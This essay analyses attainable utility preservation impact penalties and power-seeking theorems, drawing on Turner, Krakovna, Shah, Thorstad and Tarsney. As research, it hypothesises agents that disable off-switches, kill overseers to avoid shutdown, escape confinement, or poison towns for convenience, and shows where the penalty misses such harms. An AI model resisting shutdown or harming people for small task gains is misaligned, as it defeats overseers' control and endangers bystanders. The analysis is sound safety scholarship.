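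The third row is Krakovna's case, where the penalty is zero even if losses count. The last two rows depend on Turner's third change, max(Δ, 0), which turns every loss into zero. A pandemic that killed the technicians and closed the lab would reduce the agent's ability, so ordinary AUP would penalise it, but AUP with this change would not.

The formula also discourages repairing the harm. If the pandemic closes the lab and the agent could reopen it by treating the surviving technicians, treating them would leave the agent better able to design viruses than waiting would. The formula therefore penalizes the treatment as a gain in ability, even though it did not penalize the release of the virus.

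### How far the agent's own interests protect people

Turner was right that an agent usually has its own reason to avoid such losses. Switching the filter off earns 0.1 more points than leaving it on. With a 50% chance that the lab closes, the agent would expect to lose 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 points of later reward, so it would leave the filter on even without a penalty.

But this motive depends on how much later reward the agent would lose in the pandemic, and the number of deaths doesn't affect it. If the chance of closure is only 1%, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.08, and the agent does better with the filter off. A penalty on losses could still make the agent keep the filter on, since the scaled penalty would be 0.011 and any λ above about 1.7 would be enough, but a penalty on gains alone would not be enough at any λ.

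Krakovna's condition that the pandemic doesn't increase the agent's ability also matters. Suppose overseers have a 10% chance of permanently closing the project at the next step, and the pandemic would kill them first. Doing nothing then leaves the agent with an attainable utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while releasing the virus leaves it with 9. The scaled penalty for the release is 0.9/7.29, or about 0.12. Reading the textbooks has the same scaled penalty in this situation, so even when the formula penalises the pandemic, the penalty may be no larger than the one for a harmless action.

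This undermines the usual way of setting λ, which is to lower it gradually. Turner argued that doing so is safe if catastrophic plans carry a much larger penalty than the most impactful reasonable plan, for example ten times as large. He had in mind catastrophes that involve gaining power. In Krakovna's case, the catastrophe has a penalty of zero, which is lower than the reasonable plan's penalty.

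A reader later raised a similar case with Turner. An agent that makes paperclips builds self-replicating machines to produce them, without designing a way to stop the machines. It puts a barrier around its own factories and lets the machines consume the rest of the world. The reader wasn't sure this was realistic, but observed that an agent can do great damage with resources it already has. The same is true of Krakovna's virus designer, because people gave it the lab and everything else it needed to cause a pandemic.

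### The dispute over side effects

Krakovna's example came late in an exchange with Turner in May 2020. She had begun by objecting, much as Shah did, that the agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want. She thought random auxiliary goals had a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter to people. She also argued that the agent-reward version cannot avoid side effects "even in principle", whereas designers can easily make AUP with random goals avoid them by penalising decreases.

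This objection seems correct for side effects that don't improve the agent's prospects. The agent-reward version covers only one goal, which a broken vase may not affect, and it doesn't penalize losses anyway.

Turner largely accepted the point about side effects but disputed its importance for very capable systems. He wanted to design an agent that would put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. He argued that a smart enough system may realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, so it will avoid breaking them as long as people have power over it. Preventing both power-seeking and smaller side effects requires preventing power-seeking, so he worked on that first. He agreed that approaches based on the agent's own reward were "wildly inappropriate" for settings such as SafeLife.

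The argument about getting into trouble is reasonable for broken vases, which people can see and respond to, but weaker for the virus, because the dead can't respond and survivors may never trace the virus to the lab. The agent-reward version also weakens the deterrent, because a greater risk of being switched off is a loss of ability and so no longer adds to the penalty. Only the lost task reward can then discourage the agent.

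Turner's next reply in the thread was about how confident his proposal had sounded and didn't address the virus. In a footnote to his 70% estimate that the conjecture is true, he does acknowledge that Krakovna had offered intuitions against it.

### One test on one board

Krakovna also objected that nobody had validated the new version experimentally. Turner called this incorrect, but said it would be fair to say nobody had validated it thoroughly. Krakovna answered that, as far as she could tell, it had been tested only on Correction, the board with the off-switch.

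With the final formula, including the new denominator, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower. A simple version of ordinary AUP without planning did so for any λ up to 1. The final formula is therefore better at preventing this one way of gaining power. But an agent that leaves the switch alone on this board never completes its task, so the test can't show whether the penalty allows useful work.

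Krakovna suggested a better test, in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there and take over the world, or do nothing. The agent-reward version would pass if the agent chose the first option. She suspected that the agent would instead take over or do nothing, depending on λ. Turner was curious about further tests and said that a grid world based on Armstrong's work on subagents would make a good project.

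### Shah's doubt about the idea itself

Turner summarised his proposal as optimising the objective without becoming more able to optimise it. Shah replied that he did not know what this meant. Optimising for something means acting over time to get as much of it as possible, and becoming more able to optimise for it means doing something now that allows more of it later. If the agent avoids everything of the second kind, only actions with immediate reward remain. The closest meaning Shah could find was "be myopic", which would make the agent useless.

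Turner described a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted two plans that each produce ten paperclips a day. One does only that, while the other also takes over the planet and controls factories that could make millions but never do. He thought there was a natural difference between the two plans, even if no existing formula captured it.

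Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because the boss has named what the manager must not do. Even then, he was unsure whether the instruction would allow repairing broken machines, making employees work longer hours or finding a better source of steel. He also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off a full answer.

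Shah supported his doubt with some algebra. He considered a predictable world in which rewards depend only on the current state and nothing changes while the agent does nothing. If the scale is constant and the agent never does worse than waiting, each step earns

R(s) − λ × (V(next state) − V(s))

When these rewards are added up over time, each later state's V counts as a penalty when the agent arrives and as a credit one step later, which discounting makes slightly smaller. Apart from a constant, the total is equivalent to giving the agent R(s) − kV(s) in each later state, where k is λ(1 − γ)/γ. The agent therefore loses reward in proportion to how good its position is. Shah thought this was more like satisficing, or settling for a good enough result, than like measuring power.

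A small example shows why such an agent may do either nothing or everything. Suppose a task takes n steps and pays 1 point on the last, and the penalty has no scaling. Every step before the last brings the agent closer to its reward, so it counts as a gain in ability. Finishing is worth γ^(n−1), and the penalties along the way add up to λ(n − 1)(1 − γ)γ^(n−2). The agent therefore starts only if

λ < γ / ((n − 1)(1 − γ))

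For a ten-step task with γ at 0.9, the limit is exactly 1. The agent takes the fastest route to its reward below that limit and never starts above it.

Suppose there is also a five-step route that kills bystanders, and the agent cannot change routes once it has set out. The short route is worth taking when λ is below 2.25. The safe ten-step route is worth taking only when λ is below about 1.1. This is slightly above the earlier limit because turning away from the short route lowers the agent's ability, so the first step incurs no penalty. Even below that limit, the short route scores higher. If designers gradually lowered λ, the first useful thing the agent did would be to take the route that kills bystanders.

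### What Turner and Krakovna concluded later

Turner initially gave 65% odds that penalising gains in an agent's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalising gains for other goals when the agent is superhuman. About a year later, he thought instead that penalising the average gain across goals gave more sensible incentives. A reader had asked how an agent could make paperclips if moving its arm towards the wire already incurred a penalty. Turner agreed that the formula penalises an agent for moving towards its objective and called this weird. He still hoped for a good way to penalise the agent for becoming better at its own goal.

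Returning to average gains would close some, but not all, of the gap that Krakovna identified. If the penalty still excluded losses, it would not apply to a pandemic that left the agent no better able to achieve any of its goals.

Turner also broadly agreed with Armstrong that an agent could undermine the penalty by restricting its own future actions, for example through a helper. He clarified to Shah that he had been defending the idea of penalising power, and that even if the idea was right, this was only mild evidence that any formula would work for superintelligent agents.

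By 2022, when he finished his doctorate, Turner considered AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Krakovna agreed that such measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and had moved on too. But she thought Turner's mathematical work on power-seeking was worthwhile. She found it plausible that researchers could build on it to create systems without incentives to seek power, or with such tendencies limited to a safe set of options.

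Krakovna's view of the main danger is now close to Turner's. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10% and describes misaligned power-seeking as her central threat model. This is compatible with her virus example, which requires only that some catastrophes happen without power-seeking.

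## Very capable agents whose ability hardly ever changes

Krakovna's virus designer could lose attainable utility because the pandemic might close its lab. A more capable agent could build another lab, so the same pandemic might delay its work by only a few days. At the extreme, an agent could get close to the best possible value for every goal from almost any situation. Such an agent's attainable utility is saturated, so destruction barely changes it.

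Turner noticed the problem in 2020, while adapting AUP to superhuman agents. AI safety researchers had long discussed "boxing" a superintelligence, or confining it to an isolated computer. Turner concluded from this discussion that a box would barely reduce the agent's near-optimal attainable utility, presumably because the agent would expect to escape. He asked whether anything short of shutdown would significantly change its power. If confinement barely changes the agent's attainable utility, destroying a distant city probably won't change it much either.

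### Little room near the ceiling

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, attainable utility can't exceed M = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that an agent could still attain at least (1 − ε)M for every auxiliary goal after any action it is considering, including the no-op. An action can then change each goal's value by at most εM, and each goal adds at least (1 − ε)M to the scale, so

Penalty / Scale ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

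With ε at 0.01, the scaled penalty for these actions never exceeds about 0.0101, whatever they do to people. Dividing by Q(s, no-op) can't compensate for how little the agent's attainable utility can change, because Q(s, no-op) is close to M. Turner pointed out that this denominator makes the problem worse, since it grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty for the same absolute change.

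He was thinking mainly of gains. He thought an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. As an invented example, suppose w units of resources let the agent attain w/(w + 1) of the maximum. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes 8 more units and has a scaled penalty of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 90 more units, but has a scaled penalty of only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

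Losses shrink in the same way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measures power as an agent's average attainable utility over a range of goals, excluding the reward for its current state and rescaled to the range of a single reward. The paper proves that power is greatest when the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. If a random goal gives each of n such states an independent, uniformly distributed score between 0 and 1, the agent's power is the expected value of the best score, n/(n + 1). Destroying half of the states then reduces its power by a fraction of 1/(n + 2).

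| States to choose from | Power before | Power after losing half the states | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.10% |

With many random goals, the relative loss is roughly the scaled penalty that AUP would apply. The relative loss from destroying half of everything is therefore about 250 times smaller for an agent with a thousand options than for an agent with two. The small grid worlds in which AUP did well have at most a few dozen states, so they correspond to the top rows of this table.

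### Patience

An agent may also lose little attainable utility because it could rebuild what it destroyed. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for each step a town is standing, and the agent flattens the town for building material. If it could rebuild the town in k steps, it would miss only k steps of reward, so the relative loss is 1 − γ^k.

| Steps needed to rebuild | Relative loss at γ = 0.996 | Relative loss at γ = 0.99999 |
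|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1% |

At γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67, the defaults in the grid-world experiments, the penalty for flattening the town is 0.66 points for an agent that needs 1,000 steps to rebuild it and 0.03 points for one that needs 10. If the building material is worth an extra 0.1 points to the task, the penalty deters only the slow builder.

The effect also occurs in environments other than towns. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in those states differs by at most 1 − γ. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses a broader result by Wei and colleagues for worlds in which an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. In these worlds,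 attainable utility multiplied by 1 − γ is always within (1 − γ)D of the best average reward per step, which is the same for every starting state. As γ approaches 1, the starting state stops affecting this scaled utility, even if the agent starts in a state left by a catastrophe.

Lowering γ would make temporary losses count for more, but it would also hide harm that reaches the agent late. If a loss begins after d steps and lasts for k steps, its share of the goal's total value is

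γ^d × (1 − γ^k)

For a loss that begins after 100 steps and lasts for 10, the share is at most only 3.5%, which it reaches when the discount factor γ is about 0.99.

Making the agent more patient, by raising γ, also removes an unwanted penalty, through the same mechanism that removes the penalty for repairable destruction. In the grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that at low values of γ the agent was penalized heavily just for moving around, because its attainable utilities then depended on its immediate surroundings. On the Options board, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ came closer to 1, which the researchers attributed to the values being harder to learn. This result is little evidence about saturation, because a crate stuck in the corner of that board stays there permanently, whatever the value of γ.

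### Being able to restore something

Attainable utility is how much the agent could get if it pursued the auxiliary goal from now on. But the agent pursues its primary goal, so it has no reason to rebuild the town, which may lie in ruins forever. The penalty is still small because the agent could rebuild the town, which keeps its attainable utility near the maximum.

Restoration here also means only satisfying a reward function. If the goal counts inhabitants, the agent could satisfy it by bringing in settlers, and the town would count as restored even though bereaved families would not get back the people they lost. Designers could write a goal that names particular people, though AUP was meant to make such lists unnecessary. If nobody can bring those people back, their deaths reduce the goal's value to zero at any γ. The result about D would not apply either, since the agent could no longer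 return to a state in which they were alive.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* models an agent that learns its true goal only later. Turner and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the agent has equal power in every state, its ability to pursue future goals does not affect what it should do. Until it learns the true goal, it should maximise the average reward of the possible goals. That average could still protect people if enough of the possible goals reward their survival. AUP, however, uses the primary goal in place of the average, and that goal may have nothing to do with people.

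If γ is also 1, so that the agent doesn't discount later rewards, every way of behaving before the correction is optimal. A finite period of ruin makes no difference when it is followed by an endless future in which the agent can do equally well from any state. I find this the clearest warning in the theory, because the proof is sound and the only problem is the premise that everything lost can be recovered.

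### Dividing by the cost of waiting

Turner fixed this by dividing the penalty by V(s) − Q(s, no-op), which is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, instead of by Q(s, no-op). Suppose V(s) is 0.990, Q(s, no-op) is 0.989, and an action changes the agent's ability by 0.0005. The old scaled penalty is 0.0005/0.989, or about 0.0005, and the new one is 0.0005/0.001, or 0.5. If doing nothing is already optimal, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

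The new denominator also helps when shutdown is still some minutes away. The old penalty for preventing shutdown is then close to zero, because the one-step comparison shows only a small change. The new formula divides that change by an equally small number, so the penalty stays substantial.

The repair would also correct for the agent's patience if losses counted toward the penalty. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step of work and nothing while it waits, so the denominator is 1. The rescaled penalty for an act that stops its work for k steps is then (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). For ten steps, the penalty is 9.8 at γ = 0.996 and 10.0 at γ = 0.99999. It is roughly the number of steps that recovery takes, however patient the agent is.

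But Turner's final formula penalises only gains, so it counts this loss as zero. Even if the formula penalised losses too, it would give the same penalty for flattening a town of suppliers that the agent could replace in ten steps as for closing the agent's factory for ten steps to repaint the walls. A change of exactly zero, as in the poisoned town, stays zero when divided by any positive number.

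A reader of Turner's proposal pointed out that when the agent's best available action is extremely good, the denominator, V(s) − Q(s, no-op), is large, so moderately good ways of gaining power incur only a small penalty. In the example above, a denominator of 0.1 would reduce the penalty from 0.5 to 0.005. The agent might therefore arrange to have one enormous opportunity open while it takes a smaller one, such as giving up distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might prevent this, and that the proposal depended on keeping a wide enough gap between the penalties for catastrophes and those for reasonable plans.

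### An all-powerful agent

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes judging a design by imagining that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. He argues that if the result would be bad, only the AI's limited knowledge and capability were preventing it, and the programmers should have written different code.

Turner applied this test to his 2018 design, which uses the penalty for a trivial act as the unit of impact. An all-powerful agent can reverse anything, so no act changes what it can attain, and the unit of impact falls to zero. In that case, a failsafe gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01. The agent can get at most 1 from its task, so any action would leave it with −0.01 or less, and it does nothing.

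Turner called this result trivial and unrepresentative, but it does show that the failsafe matters. The 2019 version has no failsafe, and in that version an all-powerful agent's penalty is zero divided by a large positive number, so AUP doesn't restrain the agent.

But the failsafe works only when the unit is exactly zero. For an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware, Turner expected the unit to shrink along with other impacts, leaving the agent with about the same impact budget as before. It might make several times as many paperclips, but only by using that budget more efficiently. This assumes that the impacts of catastrophes and paperclips shrink in proportion. If the agent could recover from wrecking a city as easily as from spending the energy for one paperclip, both acts would have a scaled penalty of 1.

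### An agent that foresees everything

Shah raised the separate difficulty that a perfectly optimal agent in a predictable world never changes its estimate of how well it can get what it wants. Turner counts an event as impact only if it changes that estimate. If the agent plans to seize a factory on Thursday, its expectations on Monday already include the factory, and it learns nothing new on Thursday, so impact in Turner's sense is zero throughout the plan.

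Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds that involve chance. An optimal agent may have good or bad luck, but it can't expect its estimate to move in either direction, so its expected impact is still zero. The same applies to power, since the agent in a sense always had whatever power it was going to gain. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power". He suspected that people use a rough heuristic to judge whether someone else is gaining power.

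According to Shah, two features of AUP's formula keep the penalty from being zero. First, it measures the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. That ability can change even if the agent foresees everything, because an agent pursuing its primary goal isn't acting optimally for the auxiliary ones. Second, it compares the agent's real prospects with those after a no-op, which a perfect planner might never choose. Shah thought that using auxiliary goals was a good proxy for measuring power except in very strange circumstances, though a superintelligence could exploit it. The agent-reward version drops the auxiliary goals and keeps only the comparison with a no-op.

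Turner answered that he wanted to penalise power in the intuitive sense, meaning the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. By that standard, an agent that acquires a fortune gains power even if it always knew that it would. Shah objected that "be nice" would also solve the problem if designers could robustly reward what people intuitively consider nice. He granted that there is more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to humans. Turner's standard gives up part of this advantage because it compares the agent with a human observer.

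### Where saturation begins

Saturation sets in gradually, and it matters sooner when the agent gains more from causing harm. By the bound above, the penalty can outweigh at most λε/(1 − ε) points of extra task reward. With λ at 0.67, that is 0.074 points for an agent that can always attain 90% of the maximum, 0.007 at 99% and 0.0007 at 99.9%. Raising λ to 100 would let the penalty outweigh up to 0.1 points at 99.9%. But an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown would then also be penalized by about 0.1 points, so the agent might hesitate to do anything useful.

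The main limit on saturation is shutdown, which takes away everything the agent could attain, however clever it is. An agent that people can reliably switch off is therefore not saturated with respect to acts that might provoke them to do so. An agent is probably fully saturated only once it no longer expects anyone to succeed in stopping it. Saturation can come much earlier for easy goals and harms that nobody will trace. For example, a web server that runs 99.9% of the time already attains 0.999 of the maximum for the goal of staying on, without any intelligence.

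Turner's experiments did not measure where saturation begins. The nearest figures come from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, where Turner and colleagues compared an AUP agent with an unpenalised one on 1,000 random goals. Each agent's score combined its reward over ten steps with what it could attain afterwards, up to a maximum of 250. On the Options board, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the goals, by an average of 15.59 points, or about 6% of the maximum. On the Damage board, it did better on only 49%, and its average advantage was 1.22 points, or 0.5%.

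The researchers were unsure why the boards differed. One possibility is that an agent that has removed the pacing block can still find a good state for most random goals and stay there. The AUP agent still avoided the block, since even a small penalty is enough when the harmless route is nearly as good for the agent. A direct test would keep the destruction the same, give the agent increasingly fast ways to recover, and record when it stopped taking the harmless route.

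## Whether an agent that seeks no power has reason to cause catastrophe

A gap in the penalty does little damage if agents have no reason to exploit it. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) argued that they seldom would have one. The conjecture is that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An optimal policy is the way of behaving that best achieves a goal. So, according to the conjecture, when the best way to achieve a misaligned goal would ruin people, that is usually because the agent benefits from taking power.

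### The premises

The conjecture rests on two premises. The first is that as long as people still control the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high, so they haven't suffered a catastrophe. The second is that realistic agents have an incentive to take this control only to gain power for their own goals.

Turner supports the control premise by comparing people with an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. That agent loses everything once someone ties one, whereas people can recover from most events if they still have energy, resources, time and competence. Much of what people value also adds up across places and times, so after a disaster in one place they can still improve things elsewhere. Turner also considers a trauma that leaves humans, and no other creatures, unable to get what they want. He argues that it would also ruin their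 ability to survive or to build red cubes, so they would lose power in general.

Turner supported the motive premise by pointing to competition for resources. If one settler seizes another's land and hires guards, the first could still give the land back, but the second can do almost nothing with it. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but most goals require resources that others are using. An agent that makes paperclips doesn't hate people, but they are in its way. Turner also cited his theorems on power, which suggest that the best way to pursue a goal usually involves gaining more control over the future.

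Turner allowed exceptions. Some misaligned goals are harmless, such as one that the agent achieves best by doing nothing. A goal that values harming people leads to catastrophe directly, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war. His claim is about what usually makes catastrophic behaviour optimal, so these individual cases don't refute it. He also set aside risks from many people deploying such agents at once.

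In 2020 he thought the conjecture was 70% likely to be true. If it is true, he thought it 85% likely that an agent that pursued its goal without becoming better able to pursue it would avoid catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the method works, at least in concept.

### What "tend to" leaves open

Turner summarised the argument for penalising power as a contrapositive: if catastrophe implies power-seeking, then no power-seeking implies no catastrophe. The inference is valid if the first implication is a strict rule, but he noted that the conjecture isn't one.

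Suppose 100 misaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, 90 of them because the agent gains power. A perfect penalty on gaining power stops those 90 policies, which leaves 10 catastrophes. Each of the 90 agents then switches to its next-best plan. If one in ten of these plans is catastrophic without gaining power, 9 more catastrophes follow, for a total of 19. The conjecture describes what is optimal without a penalty, so it doesn't predict how often these next-best plans would be catastrophic.

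### Losing control when nobody takes it

The control premise implies that a catastrophe must end people's control of the future, while the motive premise concerns agents that take control. A pandemic or a nuclear war could end human control by killing people, without anyone gaining anything. Neither premise gives an agent a reason to avoid causing such an event.

Krakovna's argument from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change shows that catastrophe is possible without a takeover. It shows less about whether an agent would have a reason to cause one, because a pandemic can happen without anyone having a reason to cause it. Her most useful case for that question is climate change, because people burn fuel for their own benefit while much of the damage falls on others. Turner could answer that burning fuel is a way of gaining power, because energy helps with most goals. But the people who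 burn it don't benefit from the floods that displace others.

The control premise also sets a high bar for catastrophe, because it concerns humanity's long-term prospects. If the warehouse agent kills everyone in the poisoned town, the rest of humanity still controls the future. Turner is right that people elsewhere can go on to make good lives, but the deaths are still a serious harm. So even if the conjecture is true, an agent that seeks no power could kill thousands of people.

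### Useful, cheap and accidental harm

The debate about motives conflates three kinds of harm. We can separate them by comparing the agent's plan with an imaginary version in which the victims are unharmed but everything else happens the same way.

Harm serves the goal if the agent would do worse in an imaginary version of events where its plan left the victims unharmed. For example, an agent might kill its overseers because they would otherwise switch it off. Harm is merely convenient if the agent would do equally well in the imaginary version, but every real plan that spares the victims would leave it slightly worse off. The warehouse agent gains nothing from the deaths in the town and poisons the water only because safe disposal takes longer. Harm is accidental if the agent doesn't foresee it.

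| Kind of harm | Example | Does the conjecture attribute it to power? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the goal by adding power | Killing overseers to avoid shutdown | Yes |
| Is itself the goal | An agent that values people's suffering | No, an exception Turner names |
| Merely cheap | Poisoning a town to save time | No |
| Accidental | Mismanaging a power grid and triggering a war | No, an exception Turner names |

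The virus's escape is an accident if the AI doesn't foresee it. If the AI knows the virus could escape and skips a precaution to save time, it is knowingly accepting that risk because avoiding it would take longer.

The most serious omission is harm caused by indifference. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent that is indifferent to its surroundings will accept major disruption for a tiny advantage. Turner wrote that, power aside, agents "don't otherwise seem incentivized to screw us over hard". That is true if it means that few agents want the harm itself, but an agent with no incentive to spare people can hurt them without wanting to.

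How often indifference leads to harm depends on which plans are available. Suppose 1 in 100 plans for a typical task would be disastrous for someone, and whether a plan is disastrous is unrelated to how well it works. The agent's best plan then has a 1% chance of being disastrous. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If precautions take time or money, the risk is higher, because plans without them tend to score better.

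Such harm also requires little power by some measures. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. Empowerment, which measures an agent's control over outcomes, is one bit for this button, the same as for a desk lamp switch.

### When an agent gains by running down what it ignores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions an agent does have a reason to reduce everything its goal leaves out. They describe the world by a list of features that a person cares about, each of which raises the person's utility. The designers can include only some of these features in the agent's goal. The model makes three main assumptions:

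1. The features compete for shared resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases whenever any feature increases.
2. Each feature has a minimum level.
3. The agent's goal increases with every feature it includes, and the agent eventually pushes the goal as high as the constraint allows.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal must be at its minimum. Suppose instead that it settles with an omitted feature k above its minimum. Lowering k slightly reduces C, which leaves room to raise an included feature j. The goal does not depend on k and increases with j, so the new state is better for the agent. The old state was therefore not the best the agent could reach, which contradicts the third assumption.

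Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds invented starting values, a minimum of zero for each feature, and the assumption that the system shifts resources evenly.

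| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's goal | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

People benefit at first but end up worse off than when the system started. A second theorem applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In that case, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation ends at or below that level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

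The agent in this model does not need to become more powerful. Turner could argue that taking resources from people is a way of gaining power, which is true of an agent that stockpiles them, but an agent may also use them up immediately. If an agent running a factory diverts a town's drinking water to cool the machines for a day, the factory produces more that day, but the agent has no more power the next. The agent therefore has a reason to harm the town, and a penalty on gains in later ability would not apply.

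The result depends heavily on the assumption of shared resources. If the villagers beside the chemical plant use nothing that the plant could use, their deaths free no resources, and the agent has no motive under the theorem to kill them. But if the plant keeps its waste gas out of the village with a filter, and the filter uses electricity that could go into production, the theorem applies. An agent that optimises hard enough will switch off every precaution that uses resources and does nothing for its goal. Harm that takes few resources to cause is therefore a predictable result of optimisation, whereas the earlier calculation treated it as a matter of chance.

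Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a wasteful robot, which might destroy a huge amount of a feature omitted from its goal for a minute gain on that goal. If designers must guard against the worst such behaviour, the best they can do is switch the robot off at once and gain nothing. The researchers therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices no more than it must to make the same progress on its goal. This assumption rules out wasteful harm, but a real agent that makes mistakes may not satisfy it.

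One of their remedies is to have the robot hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen goal is a real gain for people. This protects the features directly, whatever happens to the robot's power, but the researchers acknowledge that it is difficult when the omitted features are numerous and unknown.

### Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems

Other critics doubt that agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that a case for existential risk must also show that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other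 people's welfare.

His main target is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in which Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open. They count by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. For example, an agent might have four states in which it could stay forever, one of which is shutdown. If all four rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the reassignments. A patient agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

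Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of this ability in order to help humanity or save the whales. The step from keeping options open to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture in their paper.

He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland, which would be a simple fix for the danger. If Turner's defenders reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much like being switched off, then we also can't infer much from the number of states about how the agent will treat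 shutdown.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about what a trained agent will want by reassigning rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but his upbringing made it very unlikely that he would have them. Training may similarly make some goals far more likely than others.

This criticism lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe, but it also weakens the conjecture, which is true only if power-seeking is the usual reason for catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8% from power-seeking and 2% from other causes, so that power-seeking accounts for 80% of the total. If Thorstad's objections reduce the 8% to 1%, the total falls to 3%, and power-seeking accounts for only a third of it.

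His point about values also applies to harm that takes little effort, since an agent that cares about people wouldn't poison a town for convenience. He reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and he takes this as evidence that language models have such values. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent with tools and a task would behave, which researchers can test directly.

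*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, also discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so if the resources would be more useful elsewhere. Thorstad objected there that many such theorems assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is also such an agent, since it has no inherent concern for human utility.

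### Replies to the criticism

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers the 2024 version with a more general definition of power. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes and that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it. The agent is almost certain to choose a situation that widens the range in every direction.

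However, many situations can't be ranked this way. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes must choose between two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

| What the agent wants | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
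| Any outcome but one | 1 | 0.92 |
| One particular outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Nobody can predict which power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the appeal of power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want.

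Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) similarly argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely on systems that could take over very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith has also offered a comparison that partly answers the bank-robbery example. Most people wouldn't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars.

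These replies make the motive premise more plausible for agents that could easily win control. They don't answer the objection about training, because Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals resemble random ones. He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, a group of friends orders a pizza and each would accept any other's choice of toppings, so everyone has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

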